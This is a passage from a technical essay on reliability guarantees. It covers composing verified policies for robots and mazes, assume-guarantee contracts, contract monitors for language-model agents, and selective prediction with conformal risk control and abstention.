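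Qin and colleagues checked that the skill's quality caused the changes by blending the weights of the strong reaching skill with those of each weak one in steps of 10%. Nearly even blends almost always failed, which fits the earlier evidence that networks trained from different starting points don't average well. The chains' success fell and recovered along with the blended skill's score, with a correlation of 0.94 over 33 blends.

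They then compared three ways of deciding whether to accept an update. The first compares only the two versions' scores. The second runs the whole chain every time. The third, a hybrid, uses the scores alone if they differ by at least ten points and otherwise runs the chain. All three accept a new version that scores up to about five points worse. The table shows how often each method made the correct decision, which was to accept an update only if it made the chain strictly better.

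| Method | Correct decisions | Chain tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 75.0% | None |
| Whole chain every time | 75.0% | 48 |
| Hybrid | 81.25% | 24 |

The result of running the whole chain can disagree with the correct answer because an update can pass that test despite a small drop, while the correct answer is "failure" for any drop or even a tie. The hybrid's advantage is three decisions out of 48, so the experiment is better evidence that a developer can skip half of the chain tests than that skipping them improves the decisions. The hybrid did beat a method that chose at random which half of the updates to test.

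The result also depends on having skills of clearly different quality, which Qin and colleagues found on two of seven tasks. On one of the others, every skill scored 100% alone, and on the remaining four, every skill scored zero. The second task to show the effect was opening a door. A strong grasping skill raised one failing chain's success rate by 83.3 points, but a strong placing skill, which runs last, made no such difference.

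The skills in Zhang and colleagues' kitchen averaged 98% but still failed after a drawer was left open, so scores alone would have been little help. A developer who replaced a skill there would have to measure the new version's envelope and record how it leaves the scene. The other skills' envelopes would still be valid, so a program could check all 2,016 sequences for new collisions without running the robot. Detecting other handoff failures would still require real runs. In Nouri and colleagues' chain, the lifting skill trained only on states that the old grasping skill had left, so a developer who replaced the grasping skill would have to test lifting again, even if the new skill grasped more reliably.

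## Reusing verified components in a new maze

A developer who knew every state from which a policy works, and every state in which it can finish, could check many new chains without running them. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a theorem in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Under stated conditions, the success rates of separate policies set a lower limit on the success rate of any chain built from them. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) added a full proof and an experiment in which policies trained in some mazes had to cross a new one.

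### Entry conditions, exit conditions and a minimum

The task is to cross a maze of connected rooms and reach a goal. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the attempt. Neary and colleagues split the task into components that each cross one room. A component has four parts:

- its entry conditions I, the set of states in which it may start;
- its exit conditions F, the set of states that count as success;
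- its time limit T, the number of steps it may take;
- its policy, a small neural network trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with a reward for success.

Each component also has a minimum success probability, p. The component meets its minimum if

P(reach F within T steps, starting from s) ≥ p for every state s in I.

In one version of the maze, the policy pushes a rolling ball, and the state is the ball's position and velocity. An exit condition requires the ball to be within half a metre of a given point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. Without the speed limit, a ball could meet the condition while moving too fast for the next policy to stop it before the lava.

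Components also have to fit together. For any two of them, the exit states of one must either all be entry states of the other or include none of its entry states. Suppose one component may finish anywhere within a metre of a doorway, but the next may start only within half a metre of it. This pair breaks the rule because the second component can start from only some of the first's exit states. The developer can fix this by shrinking the exit set, which makes the first component's task harder, or by enlarging the entry set, which makes the second's harder. When every pair follows the rule, a planner needs to track only which doorway the ball has reached, because the same components can run next wherever the ball stopped in it.

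### The theorem and its proof

The planner works on a simplified map of the maze, which Neary and colleagues call the high-level model. Each point on the map stands for a group of states from which the same components can start. Running component c leads to its exit point with probability p_c and to a failure point, which the system cannot leave, with probability 1 − p_c. A plan specifies which component to run at each point. If it runs three components with minimum success probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the model predicts success with probability 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94.

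The theorem is that if every component meets its minimum from every one of its entry states, then for any plan μ

P_maze(reach the goal | μ) ≥ P_model(reach the goal | μ).

The real system therefore succeeds at least as often as the model predicts.

To see why, suppose the plan runs component A and then component B. A starts in one of its entry states, so it succeeds with probability at least p_A. It may finish in some exit states more often than in others. Let α(s) be the probability that a successful run of A ends in state s, and let σ_B(s) be B's chance of success from there. B's overall chance after A succeeds is

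Σ α(s) σ_B(s), summed over A's exit states.

All of these states are entry states of B, so every σ_B(s) is at least p_B. Their weighted average is therefore also at least p_B, whatever the weights, so A and B both succeed with probability at least p_A × p_B. The same step extends the bound to a third component, a fourth and so on. If the plan makes random choices, several routes may lead to the goal, but each run follows only one, so the probabilities of the routes add up and the inequality still holds.

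Unlike the simple rule for multiplying success rates, this proof doesn't assume that the components fail independently. It also works without knowing α, the distribution of finishing states that makes robot handoffs hard to predict. But it does require each component's success rate from its worst starting state. Suppose B always succeeds from the left half of a doorway and succeeds 80% of the time from the right half. B would average 90% in a test that samples both halves equally. But if A always finishes on the right, B succeeds only 80% of the time in the chain, so the safe minimum is 80%.

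The proof has two other requirements. Each policy must act only on what it has observed since it took over, not on memories of earlier rooms. Something must also stop each component as soon as it reaches an exit state, and Neary and colleagues assume a mechanism that does this. RoboCoach used a judge model for this purpose, but it sometimes marked unfinished subtasks as complete.

### When one room proved too hard

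Neary and colleagues first tried the method on a grid maze with 1,600 states, each a combination of the agent's position and the direction it faces. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, but one action in ten has the effect of a different one. They set a target probability of 0.95 for reaching the goal.

The planner searches for the set of minimum performance levels, one per component, with the smallest sum that would let some route meet the target. It then picks the component furthest below its minimum, trains it for 50,000 steps, tests it and plans again. Once a component has used up its training budget, the planner treats the latest test result as that component's maximum performance.

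The shortest route went straight down through the lava rooms and used four components. The plan required a success rate of 1.00 from two of them and about 0.97 from the other two, since 0.975 × 0.975 ≈ 0.95. One lava room's policy reached only 0.88 after its full training budget of 500,000 steps, because random slips made the room too dangerous. The route's predicted success rate therefore could not exceed 0.88, even if the other three components never failed. The planner switched to a longer route of five components that avoided the lava. Each component needed a success rate of 0.99 (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951), and after more training the system met its target. The planner trained only components on these two routes.

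When the agent saw only a small picture of its immediate surroundings, the policy for the same lava room reached 0.94, and the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route. This was four points short of the target, so the planner again took the detour.

During training, the model's predictions closely matched the measured success of the whole system. This is good evidence that the model is useful for planning, but weaker evidence that its predictions are true lower limits, since a worst-case limit would usually lie somewhat below the measured rate.

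A single policy trained on the whole grid maze needed about 30 million steps to meet the target, compared with fewer than two million for the components. With the rolling ball, a single policy had still failed after 13 million steps, while the components needed 450,000. Neary and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair because they told the component system where each subtask starts and ends.

### Four mazes from six rooms

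For the reuse experiment, the researchers built four rolling-ball mazes by arranging the same six rooms in different ways. They trained three components for the first maze, using 150,000 training steps. In the second maze, the planner reused two of these and trained one new component. The researchers repeated the process in the third maze. In the fourth, the planner found a route made entirely of existing components. Before the ball had moved in that maze, the planner predicted that the route would meet the 0.95 target. The researchers describe this prediction as correct.

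The theorem alone doesn't justify the prediction, because it requires each component to meet its minimum in the new maze, and the components were tested in other mazes. The prediction also depends on the rooms being exact copies. For this experiment, the researchers gave each policy its position relative to the start of its own subtask instead of the start of the maze, so it received the same inputs and faced the same physics wherever its room appeared. Crossing one room also left the next one unchanged, whereas a robot that opens a drawer may block a later skill.

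Where these conditions hold, a developer with 20 components has to test only those 20, rather than all 6,840 ordered triples. A program still has to compare each component's exit states with the entry states of every other component, but this requires no test runs.

### What 300 test runs can certify

The theorem takes each minimum as given. In the experiments, Neary and colleagues estimated each one by running the component 300 times from randomly sampled entry states and calculating the share of runs that succeeded.

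For a single component, 300 flawless runs are enough to certify a success rate of 0.99 with 95% confidence. In general, with confidence c, n flawless runs certify a rate of

(1 − c)^(1/n).

For a chain, the certificates of all the components have to be correct. If the tests are independent, their confidence levels multiply, so three components need about 98.3% confidence each to give 95% jointly. The certified rate then falls to 0.9865 for each component and to 0.9865³ ≈ 0.96 for the chain.

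The table extends this calculation. Its last column gives the number of flawless runs each component would need for the chain to reach Neary and colleagues' target of 0.95.

| Components in the chain | Certified by 300 flawless runs of each | Flawless runs of each needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 59 |
| 3 | 0.960 | 239 |
| 4 | 0.943 | 341 |
| 5 | 0.926 | 447 |

The detour in the grid maze had five components, so even perfect test results would not have certified the target. The plan also allowed each component to fail 1% of the time. If each had failed three of its 300 runs, the same kind of calculation would certify a success rate of only about 0.85 for the chain.

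For a single maze, testing the whole chain is more efficient. Three hundred flawless runs of the five-room route would certify 0.99 for that route, using the same 1,500 room crossings as 300 separate tests of each component. They also avoid the worst-case problem, because the maze has one starting state and each component starts wherever the previous one leaves the ball. But the result covers only that route, so separate tests become worthwhile when the developer expects to reuse the components in many other routes.

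A more serious weakness of the certified rates from separate tests is that they apply to the average over the sampled entry states. Suppose a policy always fails from one in every 200 entry states and never fails from the others. Its average success rate is 99.5%, and it has about a 22% chance of passing 300 sampled runs without a failure. If the previous component always finishes in one of the failing states, the chain never succeeds.

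The 2021 paper suggests using Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error of an average, to put a range around the worst-case rate. With 300 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.07, so the formula would certify only 0.93 for one component with a perfect record. The formula also applies to the average, not the worst case. The researchers could have tested every entry state separately in the grid maze, which has finitely many, but not for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that sampling gives only rough estimates of the worst case, but argue that these are good enough for choosing a route. The experiments support that argument, but they don't establish the minimums that the theorem requires.

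### Covering every starting state

*Compositional policy learning in stochastic control systems with formal guarantees* (2023) trains a policy for each subtask together with a certificate, a function that gives every state a non-negative number. Until the policy reaches its target, this number must fall on average with each step. If it starts at 1 or less and is at least 20 in every dangerous state, the chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 1 in 20. A program checks these properties over the whole region, which can contain infinitely many states, so the result doesn't depend on which starting states were sampled. The method then combines the certified policies into one for the whole task.

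Calculating the average change in this number requires knowing how the environment responds to each action, and samples alone may not be enough. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that, in a general unknown environment, no amount of sampling can certify that a policy will reach its goal with probability 1. For example, a trap may open so rarely that no test run encounters it. Certification becomes possible if the developer knows a lower limit on the probability of any possible event. Such a limit is easy to state for a simulated maze with a 10% slip rate, but much harder to justify for a real kitchen or a telephone customer.

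### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have long used interfaces of this kind to verify software and hardware, under the name of assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) writes a component's contract as

⟨α⟩ C ⟨γ⟩,

which means that component C guarantees γ as long as its surroundings satisfy the assumption α. If one component guarantees exactly what the next assumes, a developer can join their contracts and drop the condition in the middle. From ⟨α⟩ C ⟨β⟩ and ⟨β⟩ D ⟨γ⟩ it follows that C and then D, run in sequence, guarantee γ under α.

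A room component in Neary and colleagues' maze has a contract guaranteeing that if the ball starts in I, it reaches F within T steps with probability at least p. The guarantee doesn't cover runs in which the ball starts outside I.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies such contracts to larger systems that contain learned parts. In the paper's simulated car, a radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance to the car ahead. Software takes the median of the three estimates, and a controller brakes if the distance is too short. The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median is accurate too, whatever the camera's estimate.

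This proof covered 35% of the driving conditions, so Vin and colleagues spent all their simulation time on the other 65%. For example, if tests showed a success rate of at least 95% in those conditions, the overall rate would be at least 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.95 = 96.75%. After eight hours of simulation, they certified that the whole system keeps its distance with probability 94.59%, compared with 91.55% when they tested all the conditions. For a drone flying along a wall, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%. These results assume that the manufacturers' specifications are correct and that the simulator matches reality.

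Vin and colleagues add the failure probabilities of separate contracts. If two contracts hold at rates of 0.99 and 0.98, both hold together at a rate of at least 0.97, regardless of how their failures are related. Each rate applies to the runs that the complete system produces, so it doesn't have to hold for the worst possible entry state. But replacing a component may change those runs. Vin and colleagues say that developers need to retest only the components that changed. By their own definitions, this is safe for unchanged components with a proof that covers every possible run, but a rate measured by testing may no longer hold.

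### Contracts for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to write contracts for agents as well. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses refunds as an example. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and it requires the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. The paper's system, ContrAgent, turns each contract into a small program that monitors the agent's tool calls. The program blocks any call that would irreparably violate the contract, and it can distinguish a mistake by the agent from a failure of the policy service.

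ContrAgent can do this without calling a model because its conditions are simple tests, such as checks on a tool's name, the amount in a field, the caller's permissions or the number of calls so far. It can stop an excessive refund, but it can't make the agent complete a correct one. If a contract requires the agent to answer every request eventually, the program can't report a failure until the session ends. ContrAgent's contracts therefore limit harm, whereas Neary and colleagues' theorem limits failure to finish the task. Xiao and colleagues describe their contracts as a first step towards composing agents, but don't yet have a theorem about chains.

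*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further by combining proofs about separate modules of an agent's tools. Reusing these proofs saves work, but the developer still has to check that each new combination is compatible. The proofs also record the conditions they depend on, so if a payment provider changes its access policy, the developer can find the contracts that relied on the old policy and recheck only those.

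A language model can also help write the contracts. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), agents propose assumptions and guarantees for each function of a program, and a formal checker tests whether they hold. If the checker finds a failure that could not happen in practice, the agents revise the contract. Vin and colleagues divided the work similarly. A coding agent wrote the proofs for their drone in a few minutes, and a checker would reject any wrong proof.

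In all of these systems, the contracts concern code, physical quantities or tool calls. Guarantees about the language model's own decisions would have to be probabilistic. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks: on the agent's plan, on whether conditions are suitable for carrying it out, and on the action as it happens. If each layer's guarantee holds 95% of the time, all three hold together at least 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 − 2 = 85% of the time, however their failures overlap.

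Bensalem and colleagues explain why developers can't yet measure these rates properly. Each step of an agent's work depends on the text before it, so the steps aren't independent samples and standard confidence formulas don't apply. The uncertainty also grows with each layer. A model update leaves the structure of the contracts intact, but developers have to estimate all the probabilities again.

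### Stating the conditions in words

An entry condition for the rolling ball limits distance and speed, and a program can check both exactly. The telephone company's refund component might need the condition "the customer has asked for a partial refund and has not already received one". Whether a message meets this condition depends on its meaning. "Refund me if you haven't already" and "Refund me, since you haven't already" use almost the same words, but only the second asserts that no refund has been paid. Other messages can mean the same thing while sharing hardly any words. Bensalem and colleagues point out that nobody has an adequate measure of distance between meanings, so a developer can't draw a boundary around the acceptable messages the way Neary and colleagues drew one around a doorway.

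The company could use another model to judge whether the condition holds, but that model would make mistakes too. Suppose three components each fail 1% of the time on inputs that truly meet their conditions, and at each of the two handoffs the judge accepts a bad input in 2% of runs. Adding these failure probabilities shows that the chain succeeds in at least 1 − 0.03 − 0.04 = 93% of runs, compared with at least 97% if the judge were perfect.

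The messages that count as refund requests include some that are confused, in several languages or written to deceive the model. The lowest success rate over all of them may be close to zero, in which case the theorem would still be true but would guarantee almost nothing. Agents also tend to carry the whole conversation from one skill to the next, so the entry state includes everything that earlier skills wrote. Starting each skill with a fresh context would remove that dependence but would require deciding what to pass on.

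One practical answer is to pass a fixed record between components, with fields for the account number, the monthly charge, the cancellation date and any refund already paid. Ordinary software can check each field, so the later components have entry conditions much like those for the ball in the maze. But the record may have no field for some of what a customer writes, such as "the shop gave me half of it in cash". The component that fills in the record also has to start from the customer's own words, and the company has only an average test result for that component.

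## Answering only what the system can answer reliably

The telephone company can limit its billing model to the cases it has been tested on and pass everything else to a person, rather than extend the model. METEO, a Canadian system, has translated English weather bulletins into French this way since May 1977.

*The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) describes a weather translation system that used two stages to select the text it translated. METEO first read a code on each message and accepted only certain types, such as regional and marine forecasts. It then analysed those messages one sentence at a time. If its dictionary lacked a word, or if a construction was ambiguous or outside its grammar, the whole sentence went to a human translator. The weather translation office had to handle 18,000 words a day. About 11,000 went to METEO, which translated some 80% of them without help, or about half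 of the office's total.

Kittredge (1981), in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada*, says these translations were reliable because the program rejected sentences it couldn't handle instead of guessing. Most of the rejected sentences had faulty punctuation, spacing or layout. A few came from forecasters who, in dangerous weather, dropped their usual telegraphic style and wrote warnings in full sentences. A program that covered such sentences would have had to be much larger and might still not have translated them well, and less than 1% of a typical text was written outside the usual style.

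The same research group then built TAUM-AVIATION, a system for translating aircraft maintenance manuals. It also left difficult sentences untranslated. Isabelle and Bourbeau (1985), in *TAUM-AVIATION*, report that it gave no output for 20% to 40% of sentences. The sentences it did translate still needed revision, and Kittredge reports that in an independent test this took at least twice as long as revising a human translator's first draft. The total cost was over 18 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human translation. The Canadian government stopped funding the project after an evaluation in 1980.

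A system that declines hard cases must also be reliable on the ones it accepts. A weather sentence that fits METEO's grammar nearly always has only one meaning. In a manual, "Remove dust cap and drain plug" fits the grammar in two ways, and TAUM-AVIATION needed extra rules about meaning to reject the reading in which the technician drains a plug. Texts as regular as weather bulletins may also be rare. Macklovitch (1997), in *MT R&D in Canada*, recalls that his group later examined scores of text samples looking for another such type and found none that combined high volume, simple language and a closed subject.

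### Coverage and selective risk

Machine-learning researchers call this approach selective prediction. The system computes a risk score r(x) for each request x, answers if the score is no higher than a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. Two measures describe the result:

coverage = P(r(x) ≤ τ)

selective risk = P(the answer is wrong | r(x) ≤ τ)

Raising the threshold increases coverage and usually increases selective risk as well.

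Suppose the company receives 1,000 requests. Of these, 600 are billing questions inside the model's repertoire, which the model answers correctly 99% of the time. The other 400 are refund requests outside its repertoire, which it answers correctly 70% of the time. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Requests answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 126 | 100% | 12.6% |
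| Answer only billing questions | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |
| Use a filter that lets through one refund request in ten | 640 | 18 | 64% | 2.8% |

The filter stops 90% of the refund requests, but the 40 that pass produce twice as many errors as all 600 billing questions. The calculation also assumes that these 40 are no harder than other refund requests. If the filter mostly passes requests that look like billing questions, the model might get half of them wrong, and selective risk would be 4.1%.

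### Setting the threshold

The company could pick a threshold that worked well on past requests, but luck may have made it look better than it is. Conformal risk control is a method that corrects for this and comes with a proof. It works as follows:

1. The company collects n labelled requests that it didn't use in training, called the calibration set.
2. It defines a loss for each request, which is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains.
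3. It chooses a limit α on the average loss.
4. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong answers, k, that the system would have given on the calibration set.
5. It keeps the most permissive threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration requests and a limit of 2%, the threshold can allow at most 19 wrong answers, since (19 + 1)/1,000 = 0.02. The 1 is added because the next request may also get a wrong answer.

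To see why this works, put the next request together with the 999. At most 20 of the 1,000 get a wrong answer. If the requests are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next one is no more likely than any other to be among those 20, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most 2%. (The threshold depends on which request came last. The full proof therefore uses a threshold computed from all 1,000, which is at least as permissive and still allows at most 20 errors.)

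Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) note in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that the guarantee assumes only that the data are exchangeable. Requests are exchangeable if they all come independently from the same unchanging source.

This limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all requests, including those the system declines. The filter in the table makes 18 errors in 1,000 requests, so it would meet a 2% limit even though 2.8% of its answers are wrong. A system that answered only 50 of the 1,000 requests and got 20 wrong would also meet it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that the error rate among answers is more useful, because anyone can see whether the system has answered.

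Selective risk is harder to control. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, but declining a request that the model would have got right increases the error rate among the remaining answers. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, assign each wrong answer a loss of 1 − α, each correct answer −α and each declined request 0. The total is zero or less exactly when selective risk is at most α. For the filter and a 2% limit, it is

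18 × 0.98 − 622 × 0.02 = 5.2,

so the filter fails. To avoid thresholds that pass by luck, Lin and Dong require the average loss plus a margin of (1 − α)/(n + 1) to be at most zero, both at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one they consider. Their guarantee is only asymptotic, which means that the limit may not hold exactly for a calibration set of ordinary size. In their experiments with a 15% limit, 14.3% of answers were wrong on a set of conversational questions and 13.8% on a set of medical ones. The system answered 46.2% and 58.7% of the questions.

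Even an exact guarantee applies only to the average over all requests. In the example, the model gets 1% of billing questions wrong and 30% of the refund requests that pass the filter, so the 2% guarantee does not hold for refund requests alone. The theorem about maze components was stricter because it required a minimum success rate from every entry state.

Conformal risk control's guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit. A developer who wants assurance about one particular threshold can instead use an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true error rate that is plausible given the errors observed.

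### When the mix of requests changes

Suppose the company set its filter when refunds were only 5% of its traffic. Out of 1,000 requests, 950 were billing questions and produced 9.5 errors on average. Five of the 50 refund requests passed the filter and produced another 1.5. Selective risk was therefore 11/955, or about 1.2%, comfortably within a 2% limit. Then a price rise brings refunds to 40% of traffic, and selective risk becomes 2.8%. The model, the filter and the threshold are the same as before, and neither kind of request has become harder. If q is the share of refund requests,

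selective risk = (0.01(1 − q) + 0.03q) / (1 − 0.9q),

which passes 2% when refunds reach about 26% of traffic.

This change is a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of requests changes but the right answer to any given request stays the same. If the company knows the new mix, it can correct for the shift by reweighting the calibration set. It counts each refund request 8 times (0.40/0.05) and each billing question about 0.63 times (0.60/0.95), which gives the right figure of 2.8%. But this estimate depends heavily on the five refund requests that passed the filter, and one more error among them would raise it to 4.1%.

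A company can easily meet a limit on errors by declining nearly everything, so it may want to promise a minimum coverage as well. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies when a developer can certify both after a covariate shift. Some combinations of error limit and coverage are impossible. For example, with refunds at 40% of traffic, even a filter that perfectly separated billing from refunds could reach only about 62% coverage before 2% of the answers were wrong, unless it could also identify which refund answers were right. The paper's procedure therefore either issues a certificate or refuses to.

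When the combination is possible, the amount of data needed depends on the slack, which is how far the requirement lies from the limit of what is possible. Leaving out constant factors, the smallest slack that a developer can certify is about

√(β/n)/κ + √(β/m) + ρ/κ.

Here β is the minimum coverage. The n labelled requests from before the shift show how often the answers are wrong, and the m unlabelled requests from after it show how many requests the system will answer. The number κ describes the trade-off between risk and coverage near the limit, and ρ is the error in estimating how the mix has changed. If ρ is negligible, halving the slack takes four times as much data.

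Liu and colleagues tested their certificates in 1,024 synthetic settings. The procedure certified 583 of them when it was given the exact change in the mix, but only 8 when it had to estimate the change. None of these certificates was false, whereas three simpler methods without the combined guarantee produced clear violations in 40, 108 and 662 settings. In a test with real data, the questions changed from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, to a similar set based on news articles, and the procedure issued no certificate. The certificates look trustworthy, but a company that has to estimate how its own mix has changed would seldom get one.

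### Tests on unfamiliar requests

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers shifts that go beyond a new mix of familiar requests. The models choose from a list of options, as a model that routes customer messages would, and give each option a probability. Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on four tasks, including sorting news by topic and answering yes-or-no questions. They tested each model under nine changed conditions, such as bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents, unusual proportions of news topics, and reworded options. Each model had three training runs, which made 27 tests per model.

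To set a threshold, they tried candidates from the strictest to the most permissive. A candidate passed if the upper confidence bound on its selective risk was below the target, and they kept the last one before the first failure. Each cell in the table gives the average coverage, the average selective risk and the number of tests where the risk exceeded the target of 10%.

| What decides whether to answer | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
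|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 43.4% / 16.0% / 15 of 27 | 55.5% / 7.7% / 5 of 27 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 53.6% / 24.5% / 14 of 27 | 73.8% / 12.1% / 9 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 37.9% / 6.4% / 5 of 27 | 55.8% / 4.8% / 3 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33.3% / 5.2% / 4 of 27 | 60.1% / 6.2% / 6 of 27 |

A conformal prediction set contains every plausible option, and the system answers only if the set has exactly one. The theory guarantees how often the set contains the right option, not the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the system answers, so the high error rates don't contradict it. The learned score estimates the chance of an error from several signals, including the number of options and the gap between the top two.

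The full system's average risk is well below the 10% target, but its risk still exceeded the target in 10 of the 54 tests. Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system hasn't seen. With a 5% target, the full system had no violations because it answered almost none of the shifted requests (0.0% with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger). It answered so few because the calibration sets were too small. With 60 to 350 answered examples, the confidence bound falls below 5% only if the observed error rate is under about 2% to 3%.

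The full system also measures how far each request is from familiar data and applies a stricter threshold to unfamiliar ones, but this made little difference. Using the stricter threshold for every request worked better, with 3 and 2 violations, but reduced the larger model's coverage by 7.4 points. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after looking at the results, so they present it as something to confirm.

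A narrow system also receives requests for which none of its options is right. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, the full system still answered about 60% of the time.

Detecting a change may be easier than staying reliable through it. Saeed and colleagues compared the proportions of labels in the model's last 50 predictions with the usual proportions. This detected 95% to 99% of the changes in class proportions that monitors based on confidence or on the model's internal representation of the text had missed. The telephone company could use a similar check without labelling anything, because its filter's coverage would fall noticeably as refunds increased, from 95.5% to 64% in the example.

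But such a check doesn't measure errors, so someone has to review a sample of the answers. METEO's translators saw only the sentences the system had rejected, and Thouin thought it unwise that they couldn't reread the others.

Lawal and colleagues found a similar pattern in engineering, where models predict quantities such as the strength of concrete. They tested 12 methods of putting an interval around a prediction that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On data like the training data, the conformal methods' intervals contained it at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. On conditions outside the training data, such as concrete older than any training specimen, the 11 methods that always gave an interval averaged between 40% and 75%. The remaining method, which reweights its calibration data, abstained on 85% of these cases. Close to 95% of the intervals it did give contained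 the true value overall, but only 67% did for concrete, where it gave few intervals.

### Separate limits for separate groups

If at most 2% of billing answers and at most 2% of refund answers are wrong, then at most 2% of all answers are wrong, whatever the mix of the two. A company can therefore protect itself against a changing mix by setting a separate threshold for each group of requests. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) does this for a tree of groups, with all requests at the top, then subjects, then levels of difficulty. The system first checks a request against the threshold of its most specific group. If the request fails, or if that group has no certified threshold, the system tries the next group up.

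Salem and colleagues call the method conformal risk control, but it uses upper confidence bounds on selective risk rather than a limit on average loss. To make all the bounds hold together, they divide the permitted chance of failure by the number of groups. For a single group, 149 calibration answers without an error certify an error rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence. With five groups, each bound needs 99% confidence for all five to hold together with 95% confidence. That requires 228 error-free answers per group, so the company would have to label at least 1,140 answers.

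In experiments, a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the proportions of the groups changed. Group thresholds exceeded it in none of 500 trials on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. On a harder set, Qwen3-4B abstained on every question. The trials support the method better than its proof does, because the tested version reuses calibration data, which adds an error term to its guarantee. That term was below 1% on average but could reach about 34% on the small ARC set.

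The company also has to recognise which group a request belongs to. If it mistakes some refund requests for billing questions, the billing limit may fail once refunds become common. A group's limit may also fail if the mix of requests within it changes, for example if a larger share of refund requests are disputed.

### Why entropy is not enough

All these methods depend on a risk score that is high when the model is wrong. A common choice is entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary:

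H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of sampled answers with meaning i. Suppose the company asks its model ten times how long customers have to request a refund. If half the answers are 14 days and half are 30, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. If all ten are 14 days, the entropy is 0, even if the correct answer is 30.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many confident errors. With Qwen3 4B, entropy was near zero for a large share of general-knowledge questions, including some the model answered correctly and some it got wrong. No threshold can separate answers with the same score. If 500 answers all score zero and 20% of them are wrong, the system can either answer all 500, with a selective risk of 20%, or answer none.

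The alternative tested was a correctness probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal representation of the question to predict whether the answer will be right. The two signals were compared by how often each gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, where 50% is chance.

| Model | Entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.4% | 81.3% |
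| Qwen3 4B | 84.4% | 88.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 82.3% | 75.0% |

Neither signal is best for every model, and the two are only moderately correlated, so combining them generally worked better than using either alone. The difference was clearest under strict limits on the error rate. On biomedical questions, entropy alone couldn't bring Ministral 8B's error rate below 15% while still letting it answer a useful share of questions, but the combined score could. On the hardest set of medical questions, adding the probe to entropy calculated from sampled answers didn't reliably help. The probe also needs labelled examples, and the experiments covered only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

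A request's unfamiliarity also predicts errors poorly. When Saeed and colleagues predicted errors using only a request's distance from familiar data, the same measure was 54% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger. Some unfamiliar requests are easy, and the system can give confident wrong answers to requests that look familiar. A company may still want to decline unfamiliar requests because it has no test results for them, but it shouldn't expect this to catch most errors.

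### What declining costs

When refunds make up 40% of traffic, the company's filter declines 360 requests out of 1,000. The model would have answered 252 of them correctly and 108 wrongly. If a person handles all 360 without a mistake, declining them saves money if a wrong answer costs more than 360/108, or about 3.3, times as much as a handoff. At 5 dollars per handoff, the break-even cost of an error is about 17 dollars. For billing questions, where the model is wrong 1% of the time, declining saves money only if an error costs more than 100 times as much as a handoff.

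People make mistakes too. If they got 5% of the 360 wrong, the filter would prevent only 90 errors, and the break-even ratio would rise to 4. According to Kittredge, weather translators made many errors before METEO because the work was so repetitive. Few stayed longer than six months. A few years after METEO took over the routine sentences, all but one of the staff had been there for at least two or three years. Thouin suggests this may be partly because the texts left to them were harder.

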